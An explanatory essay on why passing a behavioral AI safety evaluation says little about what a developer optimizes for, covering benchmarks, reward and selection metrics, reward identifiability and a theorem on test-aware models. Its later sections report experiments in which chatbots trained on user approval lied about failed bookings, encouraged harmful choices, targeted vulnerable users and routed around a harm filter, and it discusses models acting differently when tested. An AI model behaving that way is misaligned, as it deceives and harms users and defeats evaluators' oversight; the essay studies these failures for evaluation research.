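# Why passing the same behavioral evaluation says little about what a developer optimizes for

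## What does a behavioral evaluation test, and what is an optimization target?

A behavioral evaluation is a test that judges an artificial intelligence (AI) system only by its outputs. Testers give the system a finite set of questions or requests and check its replies against a rule. Companies run such tests before they release a chatbot and publish the results as evidence that it is safe enough to use. An optimization target is whatever a developer's training and release decisions actually push upward, such as the share of correct answers or the number of users who come back the next day. The target is part of the process that produced the system, and the test results contain no direct record of that process because the evaluation examines only the finished product. How much a pass still reveals about the target depends on what the test measures and on which of several meanings of "target"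 is intended.

### One evaluation from start to finish

*AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics that builds standard tests for AI. The benchmark tests general-purpose chatbots on 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and unqualified medical advice. MLCommons hired outside suppliers to write two sets of 12,000 prompts, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can practice on one set, but the official set stays secret so that nobody can train a model on it. Some prompts imitate a user who asks for harmful material outright, and others imitate a user who knows a little about chatbot safety and disguises the request, for example by posing as a safety researcher.

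Software sends each prompt to the chatbot and stores the reply. Each conversation consists of one prompt and one reply, so the benchmark cannot detect a hazard that builds up over a long exchange. A panel of language models then labels each reply as violating or not violating a standard written in advance, because people cannot read 12,000 replies for every score. MLCommons trained some of these models on replies that human raters had already labeled, and people check a small sample of the panel's labels. On medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, a reply is acceptable if it refuses or carries a disclaimer, regardless of whether its advice is true.

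The score is the percentage of replies that violate the standard:

S = (violating replies ÷ all replies) × 100%

The pass criterion is the threshold or rule that the outputs must meet. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 violating replies in 12,000. The lower grades depend on how the chatbot's rate compares with a reference rate, which MLCommons takes from the safest small models that anyone can download. A chatbot with at most half the reference rate earns "Very Good", one with roughly the same rate earns "Good", and one with at least three times the rate earns "Poor". If the reference rate were 2%, a chatbot could give 120 violating replies in 12,000 and still earn "Very Good". MLCommons intends the overall grade for people without technical training who are making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release or buy a system.

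Developers sometimes weigh an evaluation result against other evidence when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports the share of replies that stay within the company's content policies, on prompts it picked because earlier models had handled them badly. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it was replacing, but experiments with live users had shown no matching rise in undesirable replies. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

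### How a chatbot reaches its users

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a chatbot. During the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model can continue any text but hasn't yet been trained to respond in a particular way. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, written by people or by existing models, so that it produces similar ones.

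The third stage, reinforcement learning, matters most here. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and each receives a score, called a reward signal. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from a person, another model, or a rule, such as checking whether a program ran. People are too slow to score millions of responses, so developers usually train a reward model to predict the judgments people would make.

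Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give the details for the AI characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see two replies to the same message and pick the more engaging one. The reward model gives each reply a number r, and training adjusts those numbers until they fit the annotators' choices under a simple formula:

probability that annotators prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

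Annotators should be equally likely to prefer either reply when the scores are equal, and should prefer A about 73% of the time when its score is one point higher. Meta also trained models on the behavior of real users, including one that estimates whether a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Meta used that estimate to help choose replies for the fine-tuning examples.

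Most developers combine several signals. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and changing a weight changes the chatbot. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. It lists the questions behind the company's signals, including whether answers are correct and safe, whether they follow its published specification of good behavior, and whether users like them.

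Training yields more than one candidate model because a team may save snapshots at different points, vary the data or try different weights. The candidates then go through evaluations, and a bad enough safety result can block a release. Before someone decides what to launch, the remaining candidates usually go through an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares what the users do. Meta typically sends 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one and compares them over a week. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

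### Four things called "the objective"

A company that makes a homework helper for 14-year-olds might promise on its website to help students learn to solve problems on their own. That promise is its stated target, which is what a developer says it is aiming for in a policy, specification or announcement. A stated target can be sincere and still not settle how the developer chooses between versions of its product. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got what they came for. It adds that it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. That is a reasonable inference, but people also return to products out of habit, and the announcement does not specify how much weight return visits carry when the company decides which of two versions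 to release.

The training objective is the set of loss functions (measures of error that training reduces) and weighted reward signals that adjust the model. During training, our company cannot observe whether a student will manage next month's exam alone, so it uses proxies, which are measurable substitutes for what matters. Half of the reward comes from the correctness of the final answer, 30% from a reward model that predicts how clear adult raters would find the explanation, and 20% from a prediction of whether the student will click thumbs-up. None of these measures learning, and a version that gives the student a correct, clear, complete solution does well on all three.

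This kind of gap is common. Bengio and colleagues write that the mathematical objectives used in training "often capture only part of what developers intend", and they list the problem among the basic gaps in the science of AI. It can arise without bad faith, because a developer may sincerely want what it says it wants but have no way to compute it.

The selection metric is the measure that decides which trained version a developer ships. Suppose the company trains eight versions of the helper with the same reward weights and slightly different data. All eight meet the pass criterion by keeping harmful replies below 1%. In the A/B test, between 31% and 36% of students come back the next day, depending on the version, and the company ships the one with 36%. The next month, it trains eight more from that version and selects among them the same way. Return visits appear nowhere in the reward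 signals or the training code, but repeated selection still pushes the product toward whatever brings students back. The optimization target comprises both the training objective and the selection metric because a developer can leave the first unchanged and still optimize for engagement through the second.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how Slingshot AI used almost this procedure to improve Ash, its mental-health chatbot, without retraining the model. The company rewrote only the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In each of eight cycles, an automated pipeline proposed new instructions, clinicians reviewed them, and up to three candidates ran against the current version for about 48 hours. The company first rejected any candidate that did worse on safety or on sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering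 users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It then promoted the remaining candidate with the largest gain in next-day retention, or kept the old version if none had gained.

In the fourth cycle, the company used the filter to exclude a candidate that had an acceptable retention result but was sycophantic in 13.78% of its messages, compared with 2.72% for the version then in use. Retention rose by an estimated 13.2% over the eight cycles. (Combining the winners' measured gains gives 29.4%, but the lower figure corrects for the luck that usually helps a candidate win a noisy contest.) Zhu and colleagues defend retention as a proxy by noting that more engaged users of Ash also tended to improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. They concede that symptom change, one of the outcomes they ultimately care about, is too costly to measure and too slow to optimize against. A reader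 who saw only the safety and sycophancy results would learn about some faults that Ash mostly avoids, but not that the company chose the winner by next-day retention.

A model can also improve on its training objective while getting worse on the metric used to select models. When Meta compared version 12 of its character model with the previous version, the reward model preferred the new replies 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, an unusually high figure. In the A/B test, however, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Meta states that engagement is its goal. Separately from that goal, it requires its models to pass automated safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weak points.

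The learned objective is what the trained model itself tends to pursue. It results from training, and the developer does not write it down. Our homework helper might have learned to explain things well, or it might equally have learned to produce whatever looks like a good explanation to an adult rater. On most homework questions, both would lead to the same reply. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general mechanism. Early in training, a higher proxy reward usually goes with better responses. Under stronger optimization, the model moves into kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. The model can then learn to look good under evaluation without doing what the developer wanted. The learned objective matters for safety, but it is a property of the model, while the optimization target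 is part of the developer's decisions, so evidence about one is at best indirect evidence about the other.

### What a pass establishes

Passing a behavioral evaluation is, on its own, weak evidence of which training objective and selection metric produced the system. A pass is still useful because it shows that, according to the evaluation's grader, the outputs met the criterion on the tested inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of models, acknowledges that results on a finite test set do not guarantee that a particular mechanism produced the behavior, but still calls behavioral methods essential for screening systems at scale.

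Results on the tested inputs don't by themselves establish how a model behaves on other inputs. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused a benchmark request for racial slurs but did not consistently refuse reworded versions of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under standard use, but that safety performance dropped for every model tested when the prompts were deliberate attempts to break its defenses.

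Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, names three conditions for generalizing from a test: enough prompts, prompts that resemble real use, and robustness that extends past the particular prompts chosen. The first is a matter of arithmetic. Take two hypotheses, that a chatbot produces harmful output at rate p or at half that rate, and suppose that n roughly independent prompts produce no harm at all. The odds on the higher rate are then multiplied by

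[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and p at 1%, the factor is about 0.07, so a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. With p at 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, and the same result hardly changes the odds. A pass can therefore be strong evidence about common harms but weak evidence about rare ones.

Both of those hypotheses concern how often the system misbehaves. A question about the optimization target requires hypotheses about targets, and a result should shift belief between two of them only if it was more likely under one than the other. Kaur makes this point about attacks that succeed equally often against safe and unsafe models, where a failed attack is no evidence of whether the model is safe. Suppose that a homework helper selected for return visits and one selected for exam results each had a 95% chance of keeping harmful replies below 1%. A pass would then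 leave the odds between those two targets unchanged. But a helper rewarded for complying with every request, whatever the content, would probably fail, so a pass makes that target less likely. This is why the claim is that a pass gives little information about the target, rather than none.

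## Why can systems built for different objectives get the same score?

A pass criterion limits which versions of an AI system a developer may release, and the optimization target determines which of the passing versions the developer prefers. Two developers with different targets can therefore release quite different products with the same score, because the score measures only how each product performed against the criterion.

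### The limit and the preference

Let x stand for a candidate version, T(x) for its test score, c for the lowest passing score, and U(x) for whatever the developer is trying to raise. The developer releases:

x* = the version with the largest U(x) among those with T(x) ≥ c

The developer maximizes U subject to the constraint T(x) ≥ c, and a behavioral evaluation measures T. Few developers write down a single U, but the formula describes any procedure that first rejects unsafe candidates and then ranks the rest.

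Suppose that the company behind the homework helper has five versions ready for release. It requires at least 99% of test replies to be free of harmful content, and all five versions pass. It also knows how many students finish their assignment with each version and how many come back the next day. (These numbers are invented, as are all the later ones about the helper.)

| Version | Acceptable replies | Assignments finished | Students who return next day |
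|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.6% | 71% | 33% |
| B | 99.2% | 78% | 31% |
| C | 99.4% | 74% | 34% |
| D | 99.2% | 66% | 38% |
| E | 99.8% | 69% | 30% |

A company that wants students to finish their work releases B, and a company that wants them to keep coming back releases D. Both can truthfully publish a score of 99.2%. But the assignment completion rate is 12 percentage points lower for students who use D, and a parent or school could not tell that from the published score.

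The constraint still limits what either company can release. If a sixth version brought back 41% of students but scored only 98.5%, neither company could release it, even if one of them wanted to. Slingshot AI's sycophancy filter excluded a candidate for the Ash chatbot in this way. With a stricter threshold of 99.3%, only A, C and E would pass, and both companies would choose C because it is the best of the three on both measures. An outsider would be no better at guessing which company had which target, but the difference would matter less to students for now.

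### How far a pass should shift belief

A pass leaves the odds between two targets unchanged if helpers built for either are equally likely to pass. If the chances differ, a pass multiplies the odds by their ratio. For finished assignments and return visits,

new odds = old odds × P(pass | finished assignments) ÷ P(pass | return visits)

where P(pass | …) is the chance that a helper built for that target would pass. Suppose that an observer starts with even odds, and that the chances are 0.95 for a helper built for finished assignments and 0.90 for one built for return visits. A pass then raises the probability of the finished-assignments target from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. A test for instructions on building weapons might well have chances like these, since neither company gains much from a helper that provides them.

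A different test could be much more informative. Testers might simulate students who have finished their work and want to log off, and count how often the helper tries to keep them talking. If a helper built for finished assignments passes with probability 0.95 and one built for return visits passes with probability 0.20, a pass raises an observer's confidence that the helper was built for finished assignments from 50% to about 83%. This test is informative because the two targets lead to different behavior on it, even if the test is easy or the harm it covers is minor.

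Failures can be more revealing than passes. If the chance of passing is 0.95 under the finished-assignments target and 0.90 under the return target, a failure is twice as likely under the return target, and it lowers the probability of the finished-assignments target from 50% to 33%. Running many tests also helps, but ten independent passes would raise that probability from 50% to only about 63%. Ten safety tests on one chatbot are unlikely to be independent, because a model that refuses one kind of harmful request usually refuses similar ones.

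A pass is even weaker evidence if the company used the log-off test to choose which version to release, which the 83% figure assumes it did not. Suppose the company trains ten candidates for return visits, each with an independent 20% chance of passing, and discards any that fail. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A company that trains ten candidates for finished assignments is almost certain to have one that passes. A pass by the released version therefore raises the observer's probability that the company trained for finished assignments only from 50% to about 53%. Filtering may still help students, because the released version does let simulated students log off. But the company can still choose a passing version that raises return visits in some other way.

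### Harm to a small group

Averages also hide differences between systems. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, perhaps because they are in a mental health crisis, and that half of them get a harmful reply. Everyone else gets acceptable replies. The overall rate of harm is 2% × 50% = 1%. If testers draw 500 conversations at random, one per user, they should expect five harmful replies. A 99% criterion permits exactly five, so the chatbot passes about 62% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.)

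A second chatbot might give a harmful reply to 1% of users, whether or not they are vulnerable. It would have the same expected score and the same chance of passing, but a vulnerable user would be 50 times less likely to get a harmful reply from it. To distinguish the two chatbots, testers would need to sample vulnerable users separately. In 500 conversations with these users, they should expect about 250 harmful replies from the first chatbot and five from the second.

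Passing with a random sample of users puts a rough upper limit on the overall rate of harm, but gives little information about which users are harmed. A chatbot that harmed every vulnerable user would have an overall rate of 2% and would pass only about one time in 15. One that harmed 3% of all users would pass fewer than three times in 1,000.

A selection metric can detect the effect that the test misses. Suppose the harmful replies raise next-day return among vulnerable users from 30% to 80%, because the chatbot encourages them to depend on it, and that this raises return across all users by one percentage point. An A/B test with 100,000 users per version would easily detect that difference, and a company that selects for return would keep the version that caused it, even without knowing that the group existed. In experiments, training on simulated user feedback has produced harm concentrated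 in such a group.

The real groups may be smaller than 2%. According to figures that OpenAI released in October 2025, reported by the newsletter Platformer, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 0.15% express suicidal intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, those shares amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a formula for how many random samples a tester needs to encounter a rare situation at all:

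m ≥ ln(1 ÷ η) ÷ ε

Here ε is the situation's share of the test distribution, and η is the chance of missing it that the tester will accept. If η is 5%, a situation that makes up 2% of the distribution requires about 150 samples, one that makes up 0.15% requires about 2,000, and one that makes up 0.07% requires about 4,300. These samples are only enough to make the situation likely to appear at least once, and one appearance is far from enough to estimate how often the system fails.

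The problem gets worse when a situation is rarer in the test than in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Suppose that a situation makes up one in 5,000 test prompts but 10% of real use, and that harmful replies are 50 percentage points more common there than elsewhere. Srivastava's lower bound implies that, after 500 random test prompts, any estimate of real-world harm based only on the outputs will, in the worst case, be off by at least 1.1 percentage points on average, which is more than the 1% that a 99% criterion allows.

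Testers can catch more of these rare cases by looking for them deliberately. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on recognizing and responding to distress, which the company credits with reducing inadequate replies by 65–80%. Testers can also learn more from each prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful reply, rather than recording whether one reply was harmful. The highest probabilities follow a regular trend as the number of prompts grows, so the researchers fitted that trend to the ten most dangerous prompts and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast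 the risk from the worst prompt among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

This improves on a simple pass or fail, but the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. If the test leaves out people in crisis, the forecast will leave them out too. Even a perfect forecast of harmful replies would only predict behavior, which several different objectives might explain.

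### Working backward from behavior to a reward

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from an agent's behavior the reward it is maximizing. Theoretical work on this problem often assumes that the observer has far more information than a tester does, such as unlimited data or complete knowledge of the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Even under these assumptions, more than one reward usually fits the agent's behavior.

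Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of changes to a reward that leave the best policy as it was. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential in addition to the original reward:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

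*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates this with a bicycle that must ride through four positions to reach a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for moving one position forward or back and earns 100 for the final move into the goal, and later rewards are not discounted. A designer who wants the bicycle to learn faster might add 3 points for every forward move. But then the bicycle earns 2 points for moving forward and loses only 1 for moving back, so it can gain a point each time it does both, and it does best by never reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when a learning agent they had rewarded for riding toward a goal rode in circles around its starting point.

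Potentials fix the problem. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9, a forward move still earns the extra 3 points but a backward move now loses 3. A round trip loses 2 points overall, just as it did before the designer added anything. The direct route earns 106 points instead of 97. Every other route from the first position to the goal also gains 9, because the potentials in between cancel out, so the ranking of routes stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that adding potentials and rescaling the whole reward are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

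Someone who watched the trained bicycle ride straight to the goal could not tell whether the designer had paid only for arrival or also for progress. That particular ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains for many kinds of evidence, even with infinite data. An agent that always acts optimally reveals which actions are best, but not how much worse the others are. An agent that makes cheap mistakes more often than costly ones reveals more. In the standard model of such an agent, called Boltzmann-rational,

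P(a | s) is proportional to e^(βA(s, a))

where A(s, a) compares the value of action a with that of the best action, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. The frequency of each mistake indicates its cost.

But even in this model, two kinds of change to the reward don't affect behavior. One is potential shaping, and the other is moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose that when the homework helper gives a hint, half of the students learn to solve the next problem alone and half come back for more help. One reward gives 10 points if the student can work alone and none if the student comes back. Another gives 5 points in either case. A hint is worth 5 points on average under both rewards, so the helper has the same reason to offer hints, although only the first gives more points for independence.

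These results assume that the observer knows how well the agent pursues its reward. Without that knowledge, the problem is much harder. If the helper gives everyone complete solutions, and students return often but learn little, it could be pursuing return visits skillfully or pursuing student learning badly.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent's behavior alone doesn't determine its reward. The paper represents an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward and p is its planner, the process that turns the reward into behavior, including any biases and errors. For any behavior and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce the observed behavior. Other planner-reward pairs also fit. A perfect maximizer fits if the reward is 1 for whatever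 the agent did and 0 for everything else, and a perfect minimizer fits if that reward has its sign reversed.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair of reward and planner does not rule out these contrived explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A program for any of the contrived pairs needs little more than a description of the behavior, and every other pair must also contain enough information to reproduce that behavior. So the contrived pairs are among the simplest available, and the pair a sensible person would prefer is probably more complicated. Reversing both the reward and the planner in that sensible pair gives another that fits the behavior and is about as simple, but it implies that the agent wants the opposite of what it actually wants. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming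 language, but nobody has fully defined what counts as reasonable, and parts of the argument are informal.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring human preferences requires assumptions that behavior alone cannot supply. The same is true for AI systems. For example, Bayesian methods that infer a language model's reward from its replies have to assume something about how rewards shape replies. For an AI system, unlike a human brain, the developer may have records of the process that produced the behavior, and those records could replace some of the assumptions. Even a correct inference from behavior would describe only the learned objective, not the selection metric.

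### A theorem about finite tests

A chatbot's tester sees only a finite set of conversations, not infinite data or the chatbot's complete policy. The model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. A theorem about this situation needs three definitions. H_E is the finite set of conversation histories that the evaluation E can produce. A signal z is any feature of the context that correlates with being in a test, such as the wording of the system prompt. A hypothesis θ fully describes the model's behavior, both in the test and outside it, by giving the probability π_θ(a | h, z) that the model produces reply a after history h and signal z.

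The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester sees the model's behavior only on H_E.
- The possible hypotheses include ones in which the model's replies depend on z.
- Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, give the same replies on H_E but different ones elsewhere.

No analysis of the test results can therefore distinguish θ from θ′. The probability of any transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and those of the model's replies. The tester's messages follow the same rule under both hypotheses, and the replies have the same probabilities by assumption, so every transcript is equally likely under either hypothesis. The ratio of the two chances in the earlier calculation is then exactly 1, and the results do not change the odds. The hypotheses that fit a pass may include some in which the model is safe and others in which it is unsafe.

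Ordinary fine-tuning can produce a small language model that follows one policy when told it is being tested and another when told it is in real use. But the homework helper can get the same score as a helper built for a different objective without detecting tests. If the evaluation never includes a student who wants to log off, two helpers that would treat such a student differently can match on every test prompt.

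The conclusion is limited because it depends mostly on the third assumption, that a matching pair exists. The theorem does not show how often training produces such pairs, and it gives no reason to think that a model that passes is probably deceptive. Tests may still rule out many other hypotheses. The tester might also be able to tell the two hypotheses apart if models were too simple to respond to context, or if testers could examine models' internal computations as well as their replies.

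The size of the gap between test behavior and real behavior also depends on how different the two settings look. Let I be the amount of information that everything the model can observe gives about whether it is in a test, in units based on the natural logarithm, and suppose that test and real use are equally likely beforehand. For any kind of reply,

|P(reply in test) − P(reply in use)| ≤ √(2I)

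If I is 0.005, the frequency of harmful replies can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the settings, and if I is zero, it can't differ at all. Adding more prompts of a recognizable kind doesn't change I, but building tests from realistic conversations lowers it. These tests therefore give better evidence about behavior in use, although they still can't distinguish two targets that lead to the same behavior in use.

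### If two systems behave identically everywhere

A skeptic might answer that if two systems behave identically in every situation, the difference between their objectives affects no one. On this view, the difference is only of philosophical interest, and auditors have no practical reason to worry about it.

This is correct but incomplete. Skalse and colleagues likewise say that ambiguity about a reward is harmless if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same outcome. The bicycle is an example, since a rider going straight to the goal serves both designers equally well. But a passing score is not evidence of identical behavior everywhere. Versions B and D of the homework helper had equal scores but differed by 12 points in finished assignments, and the two chatbots with a 1% rate of harm treated vulnerable users very differently.

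Systems that behave identically can also diverge when their surroundings change. In the earlier example of two rewards for hints, a complete solution might be worth 7 points under both rewards and a hint 5. Both helpers would then give complete solutions, and no test with these students would separate them. But if the helpers were used at a new school where better preparation lets 90% of students work alone after a hint, a hint would be worth 9 points under the reward that values independence and still 5 under the other. If each helper acted on its reward in the new conditions, one would switch to hints and the other would keep giving complete solutions. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an observer infers a reward in one environment and uses it in another, the inferred reward can take essentially any value for actions whose consequences have changed.

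Developers also keep changing their systems. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that two models can give the same output for every possible input and still behave differently after a single harmless training update. The paper does not claim that ordinary training often creates such pairs.

Developers with different objectives can pass the same evaluation with the same product. Under the 99.3% criterion, both homework companies released version C, so their students had the same product. The following month, each company trained new candidates from C and chose among those that passed. One chose the version with the most finished assignments and the other chose the version with the most return visits, so their products began to differ even though both still met the criterion.

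## Has the gap been produced in experiments?

Several research groups have trained a model toward a new target and found that its scores on a standard test hardly changed while its behavior elsewhere changed a lot. Many of these experiments used small models and simulated users, so they are better evidence that such a gap can occur than of how often it occurs in products.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test examples. They trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same objective and changed only the random seed, which determines details such as a model's starting values. The classifiers labeled about 75.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage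 points. On heavily pixelated photographs the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a classifier's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease also diverged more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data. If changing the seed can make this much difference between models with nearly equal test scores, changing the objective might make more, but D'Amour and colleagues did not vary the objective.

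### Training a chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did vary it. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further to please simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. That model assigns a probability P(k) to each possible rating k, so the reward for a reply was the average rating:

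r = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot. They labeled the 1/16 with the highest user ratings as thumbs up and the 1/16 with the lowest as thumbs down, then trained the model to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They also used user ratings to choose which snapshot to evaluate, picking the highest-rated one because a company would probably do the same.

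The simulated conversations came from four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users describe a temptation, such as gambling, drinking or theft, and give high ratings to a chatbot that supports it.
- **Booking.** Users ask for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always fails, and the users can't see the failure.
- **Advice.** Users wonder whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they go ahead, they enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
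- **Politics.** Users ask about a political topic in a way that reveals their own opinion.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the temptations, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks of harmful choices and agree with extreme political views. In one therapy conversation, it praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets.

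Not all real therapy clients would reward a chatbot for this, so the researchers also trained versions in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The chatbot could read background notes, which implied that these users were gullible or depended on it too much and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behavior while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The harm was concentrated in a small group, as in the earlier calculation about rare groups, although nobody had instructed the chatbot to look for vulnerable people.

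The chatbot could learn to target gameable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable. When the groups' notes differed only in favorite color, the chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red, faster than it had learned with the original notes. When the two groups had identical notes and opening messages, it had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

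Williams and colleagues then ran three public benchmarks on the trained chatbots. The first uses 1,070 quiz questions to test whether a model changes its answer when the user suggests one. The second has the model give feedback on 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, to test whether it is more positive when the user claims to like the work. In the third, the model completes 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each, and software measures how toxic the completions are. The scores often stayed the same even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% of therapy users had been gameable, the scores did not differ from the original chatbot's.

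A tester who saw only these scores could not have distinguished the chatbot trained on approval from the one Meta released. The tester could still have correctly concluded that the training had not made the chatbot generally abusive or much more willing to abandon a correct quiz answer.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from public safety datasets to the training data. In some runs, these examples made up 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but it improved the benchmark scores. Anyone judging the extra safety training by those scores would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

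Filtering worked better. Before each round, another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations in which it judged the chatbot's behavior harmful. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Like the pass criterion in the earlier formula, the filter ruled out one way of raising the ratings, but training still led the chatbot to another.

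These settings make the result more likely. Real booking tools usually work, and people who try something harmful don't reliably enjoy it. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behavior can emerge under plausible conditions, and they don't estimate how common it is. They found similar behavior after training Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, so the result is not limited to one 8-billion-parameter model. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training was too unstable to produce more harm than it had with one or two. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for months.

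### Real raters and larger models

The original experiment had no human users. Williams and colleagues point to a study from about the same time by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about whether their answers and code were correct. Kirk, Liu and colleagues later collected more direct evidence about users in *PRISM-X* (2026). They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot replies in 2023. Of those people, 530 came back and talked to both trained versions, the unmodified model, and a version with personal information in its prompt, without knowing which was which.

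After one reply from each, participants preferred the two versions trained on ratings in 31.8% and 28.5% of trials, and the unmodified model in 22.0%. But the trained versions were also more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and 0.63 points more inclined to act like a friend than a tool. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a preference rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for length and other traits.

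This result confirms with real people that training on approval can increase sycophancy. The effect was much weaker than in the simulations, and participants rewarded specific, relevant answers about twice as strongly as sycophancy. But Kirk and colleagues trained on a fixed set of old ratings, whereas Williams and colleagues repeatedly collected new ratings of the model's latest version, which gives a model more opportunity to discover what wins approval. Participants' sessions averaged 52 minutes, so the study could not measure long-term harm.

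Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found a clearer gap between tests, and in larger models. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations, rewrote them in a warmer style without changing the content, and used them to train five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The warm models refused harmful requests on a benchmark about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

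On medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, however, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The researchers also trained two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

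A buyer who saw that one of these warm models had passed the refusal test could reasonably expect it to refuse most openly harmful requests, but would have no reason to infer that the developer had trained for accuracy instead of warmth.

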